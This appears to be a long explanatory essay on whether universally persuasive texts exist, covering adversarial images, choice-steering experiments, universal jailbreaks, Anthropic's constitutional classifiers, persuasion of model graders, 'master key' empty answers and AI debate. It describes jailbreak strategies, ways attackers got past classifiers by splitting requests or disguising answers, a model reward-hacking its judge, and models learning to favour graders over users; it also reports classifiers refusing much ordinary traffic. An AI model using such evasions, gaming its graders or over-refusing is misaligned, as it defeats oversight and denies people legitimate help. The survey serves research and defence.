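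Hardening probably helps because it removes weaknesses that the network doesn't share with people. A search on an ordinary network mostly finds those weaknesses, much as a search for persuasive messages can find the scorer's mistakes. Once they are gone, the easiest way to change the network's answer is to add something that also looks like the target animal to people.

That raises doubt about whether the viewers were fooled. The largest changes altered each pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range on average, roughly ten times the limit on Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes. If the search has faintly drawn a dog's face onto a frog, someone who answers "dog" has arguably described the new picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem and noted that testing people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than what people say they see.

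The method is partly universal over conclusions, in the sense used for texts, because it can start from almost any photograph and aim at any of the other eight animals. But it succeeds only 60% of the time, needs a new change for each photograph, and covers only nine conclusions. Gaziv and colleagues also say they don't know which changes work on everyone and which work only on some viewers.

### Steering choices in simple games

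Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the method to decisions. They first trained a small network to predict people's next choice from everything that had happened so far in a game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to control the game so that the first network made the choices the adversary was trained to produce. They could train the adversary against this network hundreds of thousands of times before testing it on people.

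In the first game, a player chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face whenever the choice earned a reward. The adversary had to steer her toward one particular square while placing exactly 25 rewards on each. In the second, players had to press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones, and the adversary ordered the symbols to cause mistakes. In the third, the player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The game tripled whatever she invested, and the adversary decided how much to return.

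| Game | People used to build the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Rare symbols | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than random repayments would |
| Investment, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap between the two sides' earnings |

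Like an ordinary swindler, the selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. In the game with two squares, the adversary rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose that one.

The players in that game had reason to favour the target square. It tended to give better rewards when they tried it, because the adversary hid the other square's rewards. Like the reader who saw only ten heads, they wrongly assumed that the evidence didn't depend on someone who wanted to steer them. The adversary also didn't have to overcome any resistance, because the players had no prior preference for either square.

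An adversary was also less effective against a kind of player it had not been trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple formula that estimates how much each option is worth and updates the estimate after every reward. That adversary steered the formula 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the imitation of people steered the formula 55% of the time.

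### Later versions of the two-choice game

The game with two squares comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). There are about $6\times10^{46}$ ways to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 rounds, so a designer needs some model of the player to search them. In simulations, a schedule built on the right model steered 64% of choices to the intended side. A schedule built on the wrong model steered 53%, less than the 55% from a simple schedule that a person might write by hand.

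They then held a competition between research teams. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report that quantitative models shaped people's choices more successfully than psychological principles did. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the best schedule used a model that combines several habits, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. It beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition.

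But a hand-written rule did better still in the part of the competition where the schedule could react to the player. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, guessed that people like regularity for its own sake. Their rule paid out on every second choice of the target side, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, but stopped the pattern whenever the player tried the other side. Across 262 people, it steered 69.8% of choices, almost exactly the same share as Dezfouli's adversary after training on a neural network. Different people played the two versions, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a rule based on one good idea about people can steer them as well as a strategy found by a long search.

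Players who favoured one option collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28. The stakes were tiny, though, because each reward was worth one cent.

The competition also allows a comparison between fixed and adaptive inputs, which nobody has made so cleanly with texts. The best fixed schedule, which was the same for every player, steered about 65% of choices. The rule that reacted to each player gained roughly another five percentage points. Adapting to the individual helped here, but most of the effect came from a single sequence given to everyone.

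An average of 70% still leaves many people unmoved. In George, Iyer and colleagues' *Attractor Inversion*, which studies adversaries in both the two-choice game and the game with rare symbols, 36% of players resisted. These players had initially been almost indifferent between the options. A very small network fitted to people's earlier choices partly predicted who would be susceptible, with an absolute correlation of 0.6. Such predictions could help an auditor look for hidden steering and warn those most at risk, but they could equally help a manipulator choose whom to target.

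### Sentences that excite the brain

Language is harder to search this way because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel's brightness. Greta Tuckute and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by choosing among existing sentences. They scanned the brains of people reading 1,000 varied sentences, and used the internal activity of a GPT model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to words and sentences. They then searched a large collection for new sentences predicted to produce especially strong or weak responses, and showed these to new participants. The sentences raised and lowered activity as predicted.

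Sentences with surprising words or slightly odd grammar produced the strongest responses. Plain, predictable sentences and strings of words too jumbled to make sense produced much less activity. The network seems to respond most to sentences that are difficult but still possible to understand.

Activating a reader's language network is very different from making her believe the sentence. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" are about equally easy to read, so they should produce similar activity, yet only a driver who believes the second will turn round. An oddly worded warning might excite the network more than a clear one and convince fewer people. The network is also active when someone reads a novel, even though she knows the events didn't happen.

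Two other studies support distinguishing brain activity from belief. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, found that the network responds strongly to sentences whatever people have to do with them, as expected if it processes language before the reader decides what to make of it. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of the similarity between language models and this network to the meanings of the words. A predictor that relies mainly on which words a sentence contains could easily miss a "not" that reverses the sentence's meaning.

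*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the work with altered pictures from influencing what viewers report to controlling the activity of chosen populations of neurons more exactly. Here too, researchers would still have to show that the change in activity altered what the viewer believed or did.

Searching for an irresistible text with this method would require a model that predicts belief as well as the hardened networks predict what people see in a picture. Current simulations of individual readers are far less accurate than that. The experiments with people have found reliable biases in tasks with a few possible answers and almost nothing at stake. Nobody has used the method to produce a text that overrides a reader's judgement on something she cares about, although one group changed people's decisions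 by using it on the explanations that accompany an AI's advice.

### Flashing lights

Some inputs overpower people without persuading them of anything. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue light rapidly for several seconds, and ambulances in Japan took nearly 700 viewers to hospital, most of them children. Many had suffered seizures. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or certain patterns can make large groups of brain cells fire together.

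A seizure doesn't depend on what the viewer thinks of the cartoon, and she can't prevent it by reasoning well. But the flashes contain no conclusion for her to accept, and nobody could use them to make her believe a chosen claim, such as one about taxes. They also don't harm every viewer, since millions of people watched the same episode and were fine.

The closest case involving text is reading epilepsy, a rare condition in which reading can set off a seizure. The usual trigger is the act of reading rather than agreement with the text, and nearly everyone else can read the same text safely.

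These cases show that an input harmless to most people can trigger a dangerous response in some brains. They make it a little more plausible that some people have other undiscovered weaknesses, but give no reason to expect one that everybody shares or that a persuader could use to implant a chosen belief. Protection also needn't depend on the viewer's willpower. Broadcasters now limit how fast and how strongly pictures may flash, and can check a programme before it airs.

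## Are there texts that work on nearly every language model?

Gaziv and colleagues needed a new change for every photograph. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single faint pattern that, when added to pictures of all kinds, made an image classifier mislabel most of them. The same pattern often caused errors in networks that hadn't been used to compute it.

Two years later, Eric Wallace and colleagues tried something similar with text. They searched for short runs of words, which they called universal triggers, that push a language model towards a chosen output whatever text they are added to. They tested one program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single trigger made it get nearly every case of a certain kind wrong. The words in a trigger often made no sense together.

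### One text for many requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak is a single input or strategy that works for most of the requests the model should refuse. People found the early ones by trying cover stories until one worked, but Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

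A model that begins its reply by agreeing usually goes on to help. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for a text $t$ that made agreement likely when they added it to any request $q$ on a list, for each of several open models $m$:

$$\max_t\;\sum_m\sum_q\log P_m(\text{agree}\mid q,t).$$

Adding up over requests favours a text that works whatever the user asks for, and adding up over models favours one that doesn't depend on one network's quirks. In the table of tram leaflets, this would mean searching for a column with "accepts" in every row.

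The winning texts looked mostly like gibberish. They also worked on some commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues couldn't see. They often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the texts transferred so well to GPT-3.5.

Others found much less transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy tested triggers on 13 open models. Triggers found on one model worked on some others, but with no consistent pattern. Models trained on comparisons between answers were very hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimised on those same models. The same year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that pictures optimised to jailbreak one model hardly ever worked on another.

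But a guest on *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that also worked on leading commercial ones. These reports may not conflict. A string of gibberish probably depends on details of one network's weights, while a strategy in ordinary language can exploit tendencies most models share, such as going along with the situation a user describes.

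The most direct test of the claim about nearly every model is in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI. It describes a program that recombined parts of known jailbreaks and ran several hundred thousand prompts on four leading models. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no universal one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field would have cost an attacker using the program \$58. FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either of the two strongest models would cost more than \$14,000, if one exists.

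Even this large search found no text that was universal on all four models. This doesn't prove that no such text exists, because FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and says that a skilled attacker would do better than its program. It also tested whole systems, which usually include other programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so a text that sways the model may fail because one of those programs blocks it.

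### Guards around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks from getting models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model wrote many examples of each kind, and the researchers translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety. They then trained two classifiers on the examples, one that checks the user's request and another that checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

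Universality matters here because a weapon takes many steps to make, and an amateur can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose he needs detailed help with ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting it for each. His chance of getting help with all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A jailbreak that works every time would remove this obstacle.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one strategy, and each answer had to contain at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a strategy that met this standard for all ten questions.

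The most successful attackers mostly exploited mistakes in the scoring, as the searches for persuasive messages did. Another model graded the answers by looking for expected details, so a very long answer could score well by including many of them, even if it was less useful than a direct one. Some attackers also reworded a question until it was nearly harmless and still got credit for the answer.

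The prototype was also useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers, this time targeting only chemical weapons. In automated tests, these reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

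Longer testing showed that attackers could get around this design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. A classifier that checks only the answer can't detect this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the reply together with the request. To save money, they then had a small classifier screen everything and pass on only what looked suspicious. In the final version, a "probe" does the screening by applying a simple formula to the model's internal activity. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed that activity.

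Each attacker now tried to get the model to answer eight questions. In the table below, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Guard | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
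| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the oldest design got answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that did this against either of the two-stage designs, although attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the last one.

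The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in safety is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and bounties also changed between tests. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

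Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful to an attacker if it requires the model to write in riddles. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises to Claude Opus 4 while it answered hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

### How long it takes an expert

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, covers two years of government tests on more than 30 leading models. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works for a range of harmful requests to one model, so this doesn't mean that a single text worked on all the systems.

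The jailbreaks had become much harder to find on some systems. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological weapons, which companies guard against most closely. The institute's Xander Davies explained in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that an attack on biological safeguards took five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes.

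More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks resistance depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defences. This is evidence against the hope that models will resist bad arguments simply by becoming more capable.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. According to SecurityWeek, a bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours before the launch yielded no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found one, but said that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible.

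### Are these texts arguments?

An argument works through its meaning, so a translation or paraphrase should keep most of its force. Replacing its conclusion with the opposite should usually make it stop working.

Gibberish found by optimisation fails both tests. In 2023, Alexander Robey and colleagues built a defence on its fragility. They made several copies of each request, changed random characters in each, and found that most of the optimised texts stopped working. The same gibberish works for many unrelated requests, so it can't be a reason to grant any one of them. It is compelling only in the psychological sense, like the altered photographs that a network labelled "ostrich".

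Ordinary persuasion is harder to classify. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested GPT-4o mini with techniques known to sway people. For example, they mentioned an expert's approval or first got the model to agree to something small. On average, the techniques more than doubled how often the model complied with requests it should have refused. A likely explanation is that the model learned from human writing, in which people often give in to such appeals.

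These techniques still work when reworded, so they do work through their meaning. But an expert's supposed approval is a poor reason to help with something dangerous, especially when the only evidence for it is the requester's word. In Claudia Mills's terms, the techniques are levers rather than justifiers, because they get a model to comply without giving it a good reason to.

Many cover stories would be good reasons if they were true. For example, a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal. If a poisoner claims to be a nurse and the model answers, the model's reasoning may have been sound even though the claim was false.

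Jailbreaks also get a model to act, and they can work without the model accepting any claim, so they resemble the threat to the shopkeeper more than a proof. Models that judge whether an answer is right give better evidence about acceptance, because their output is a verdict.

### Persuading a model that marks mathematics

Developers and teachers increasingly use language models as judges. Mathematical solutions are a good test of these judges, because the writer's style doesn't affect whether a solution is correct.

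In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took problems from six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added a sentence or two of persuasion, such as praise for the judge, an appeal for sympathy or a claim that an expert had checked the work. Fourteen models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasion.

All 14 judges were susceptible to persuasion to some degree. The largest average rise in scores was 8%, when GPT-3.5 raised its average on one collection from 3.88 to 4.19 after a reminder that it had approved similar work before. Among the four judges that Hwang and colleagues examined closely, stressing the writer's effort and asking for fair treatment in return raised the average score in 23 of 24 comparisons, while appealing to pity raised it in only seven. Combining techniques increased the effect, and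 warning the judge about persuasion only partly removed it.

These effects are small, and the judges were older models. They scored the wrong solutions highly even without persuasion, which is more striking. Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, gave these solutions an average of about 3.5 out of 5. Some of that may be fair credit for the correct steps, but such lenient marking is a more serious problem than the effect of flattery.

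### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a worse fault by accident. They were training a model on questions with known answers. A judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and returned yes or no, and the training rewarded every yes. In one run, the responses suddenly became very short. The model being trained had learned to write only a phrase announcing that a solution was coming, and the judge kept returning yes.

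Nobody had told the model to attack the judge, but such an answer can earn more reward than honest work. Suppose the model solves 40% of its questions and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its honest mistakes. Honest work then earns a reward $0.40+0.60\times0.05=43\%$ of the time. If the judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, writing nothing earns a reward more often. Training can also reach this strategy easily, because many real solutions begin with the same kind of phrase and the model only has to stop early.

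Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. Some were phrases like the one the model had settled on, and others were just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table gives each judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it marks as correct, on one set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---:|---:|
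| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a second collection, the worst rate was 86.7%, for the smaller version of Llama 3.

Zhao and colleagues call these responses "master keys", and the name fits fairly well, because the same blank space or phrase gets the judge to accept it as a correct answer to most questions. For Llama 3 70B, this is closer to a master key than anything researchers have found for people. But it gets the judge to accept only that one conclusion, and it hardly works on o1 or Claude 4, so it isn't universal across conclusions or models.

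Two common remedies, having the judge reason step by step before deciding and taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Larger judges were often worse than mid-sized ones. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, helped a lot. Perhaps a judge that is given the question starts to solve it, and then gives the response credit for the judge's own solution.

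Retraining almost eliminated the fault. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two new judges, without using any of the ten test responses. The new judges still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. The extra examples helped most on the second collection, which has harder questions. An earlier judge trained only on the ordinary examples did almost perfectly on the first collection but accepted some of the near-empty responses about 11% of the time on the second. The larger of the new judges still accepted one such response about 5% of the time on the second collection.

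This repair deals with one family of mistakes. A model that trains against the new judge will be searching for whatever mistakes remain.

### Learning what the grader wants

The model in that run found its empty answer by trial and error. A model that had learned to work out what a grader rewards could look for such answers on purpose, even with a grader it had never encountered.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that training can push models in this direction. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

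The models in the experiment were told what the grader favored, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find a text that fools a grader. But the result makes faulty judges a more serious problem. If a judge accepts bad arguments, a model that aims for a favorable verdict has a reason to produce them even when it could produce better ones.

### Why models are easier targets than people

A persuader who tests a text on a person gets one noisy result, and the person remembers the attempt. If the person catches a lie, the persuader's next message has to overcome their suspicion. A model without memory of earlier conversations treats each attempt as the first. In the last test by Cunningham and colleagues, the attackers made 198,000 attempts, far more than a person would sit through.

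The persuader can also measure a text's effect far more precisely on a model than on a person. Every copy of a model has the same weights, and its users can often turn off most of the randomness in its replies, so when one text does better than another on the same question, the difference is probably real. A text that works on one copy should work on every other copy too, whereas a text that persuades Ines may have no effect on Omar.

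Attempts are also cheap. In the UK experiments, 15 minutes with a volunteer cost about £3, so the \$58 it took to break Grok 4.5 would have paid for perhaps 15 such conversations.

With an open model, the persuader can also use the model's weights to direct his search, as researchers did with pictures and triggers. Nobody can do that with a human brain. Companies keep the weights of most leading models secret, so an attacker has to learn from the replies or search on an open model and hope that what he finds also works on the secret one.

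Some of these differences also help the defender. Developers can run the same searches before release, retrain the model and update every copy at once, whereas a person who learns about a manipulative trick protects only herself. The model doesn't retain earlier attempts, but the company can record them and close the account of someone who has made thousands.

For these reasons, success against models is weak evidence that a similar search would succeed against people. It mostly shows what happens when a persuader can search almost without limit.

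### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Any reader can become impossible to persuade by rejecting everything. The prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic was partly doing this. A useful reader has to accept good arguments, and the more arguments it accepts, the more bad ones it will accept too.

Suppose a judge scores each argument by how convincing it seems. The scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for bad arguments and mean 2 for good ones. The judge accepts every argument that scores above a cut-off.

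| Cut-off | Good arguments accepted | Bad arguments accepted | Chance that the best of 1,000 bad arguments gets in |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 74% |
| 3.9 | 3% | 0.005% | 5% |

A cut-off of 2 works acceptably against someone who sends the first argument he thinks of. If he searches through 1,000 arguments instead, the judge has to raise the cut-off so far that it rejects 97% of good arguments. Scott Alexander's policy of ignoring clever arguments about ancient history is a cut-off of this kind.

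A judge that is better at telling good arguments from bad ones does much better. If good arguments scored 5 on average instead of 2, a cut-off of 3.9 would let in 86% of them and still keep out the persuader with 1,000 attempts 95% of the time. This is probably why Cunningham and colleagues' second design could refuse less ordinary traffic than the first while also letting through fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt. Its classifier checks the request and the reply together, which gives it more information. Zhao and colleagues' retraining improved a judge in the same way, teaching it to reject empty answers without becoming harsher on real ones.

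However well a classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, someone still has to choose the cut-off for blocking them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers for cyberattacks to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks therefore only get the model to answer requests within this margin, and produce nothing dangerous. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it should not have looked for, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

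Users notice the guards' drawbacks. At launch, up to 5% of sessions triggered a switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its guards refused some of their test questions or sent them to the older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a switch rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench.

When attacks are rare, most of a guard's refusals can be mistakes even if it refuses very few requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attack, and that a guard stops 95% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it stops are harmless. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attack could do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak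 that adds nothing to what attackers can do with existing tools, no matter how many tasks it works on.

For some requests, better judgement about the text can't help. A security tester with a client's permission may send a model exactly the same words as a burglar, and a nurse may send the same words as a poisoner. Identical messages get the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. Anthropic blocks many requests of this kind for Fable 5 until it has better ways to establish who is asking, which it has to learn from a source other than the message.

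## Does having models argue against each other protect the person who judges?

A model can't tell from a message alone whether a nurse or a poisoner sent it. People similarly struggle to tell whether an answer is right when they lack the time or knowledge to check it. One proposed remedy is to have a second model argue against the first. How much this could help depends partly on how badly people judge answers without it.

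### Judging alone

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained to win approval. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

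| Task | What the training rewarded | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented or cherry-picked quotations. Its faulty programs became harder to read, but they passed the few tests that people wrote.

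ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* identifies two serious faults in the reading results. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right, and the model in training usually saw too little of the passage to find the answer. When the critics fixed both faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they tested only one of the two reading set-ups. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they show what can happen when the scorer can't check the facts.

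Explanations can also mislead people without any such training. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model rate how trustworthy the explanations seemed and dropped the lowest-rated ones, which amounts to a mild search for explanations that seem trustworthy. When people said they were relying on the explanation, about 65% of the time, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59 out of 7. When they said they were relying on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

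People who know the answer don't much need the explanation, so the first group probably contained most of those who couldn't have told a right answer from a wrong one anyway. But those who can't tell are also the people most likely to ask an AI.

Honest explanations don't necessarily help either. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people guessed whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People's accuracy didn't measurably change, however persuasive the explanation was.

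### How one line can settle a long dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that every model trying to persuade a judge should face an opponent. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

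Suppose Alice says that a charity's 1,024 receipts add up to £51,300. She counted one £50 receipt as £150, so the true total is £51,200. The judge has no time to add them all up, but Bob has done so.

1. Alice has to state a total for each half of the receipts. She says £25,700 and £25,600.
2. These add up to her claim, so if her claim is false, at least one of them is false too. Bob picks the first.
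3. Alice now divides those 512 receipts in the same way, and Bob again picks a half with a false total.
4. After ten rounds, one receipt is left. Alice says it is for £150. The judge looks at it and sees £50.

The judge has done ten small additions and read one receipt. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and the last receipt would have proved her right. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below an enormous limit, where the judge ends up checking whether a single number is prime.

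With only one persuader, a judge $J$ accepts an answer to question $q$ if there is some text that convinces her. With an opponent, the text must also survive every reply:

$$\exists x\;J(q,x)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\exists x\,\forall y\;J(q,x,y).$$

Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the kind of question the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take astronomically long.

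People calculate slowly and make mistakes, so the proposal also depends on the assumption that, when a person judges, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This holds easily for the receipts, because Alice can't change what is printed on them and Bob knows where the error is.

A text that wins for either side would break the assumption completely. Suppose a judge always sides with whoever sends her a certain paragraph. A liar who sends it beats an honest opponent who doesn't, so training would reward both models for finding and sending it. Once both do, the verdict depends on something like who sent it last. In the formula, some $x$ would satisfy $J$ for every question and every reply, so Bob's turn would no longer protect the judge.

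Weaker tricks may be less harmful. If a confident tone helps both sides equally and the judge still weighs the evidence, the tone's effects on the judge may cancel out.

### What happened with human judges

The earliest debates about reading-comprehension questions lasted only one or two turns and didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled people held longer debates about stories the judge couldn't read, and quoted passages as evidence. Judges did better with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer.

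In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used models as the debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. Both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggested that skill at winning helped the truthful side more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training a model to win debates against itself also made judges more accurate.

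The hidden text may explain much of this success. A debater who can quote it gives the judge new facts, much as Bob does when he produces the receipt. In 2024, another group, led by Zachary Kenton, also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, where there was no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Two later studies tested debate with judges who already held beliefs about the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy with a lone adviser. When the adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream views, those judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

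*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had private access to the right answer.

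| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain among people is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect of debate. The judges chose between two statements, so a group that started at 41% could have reached about 50% just by guessing again. It is fairer to compare the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, but that nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points because the groups had only about 90 and 80 people.

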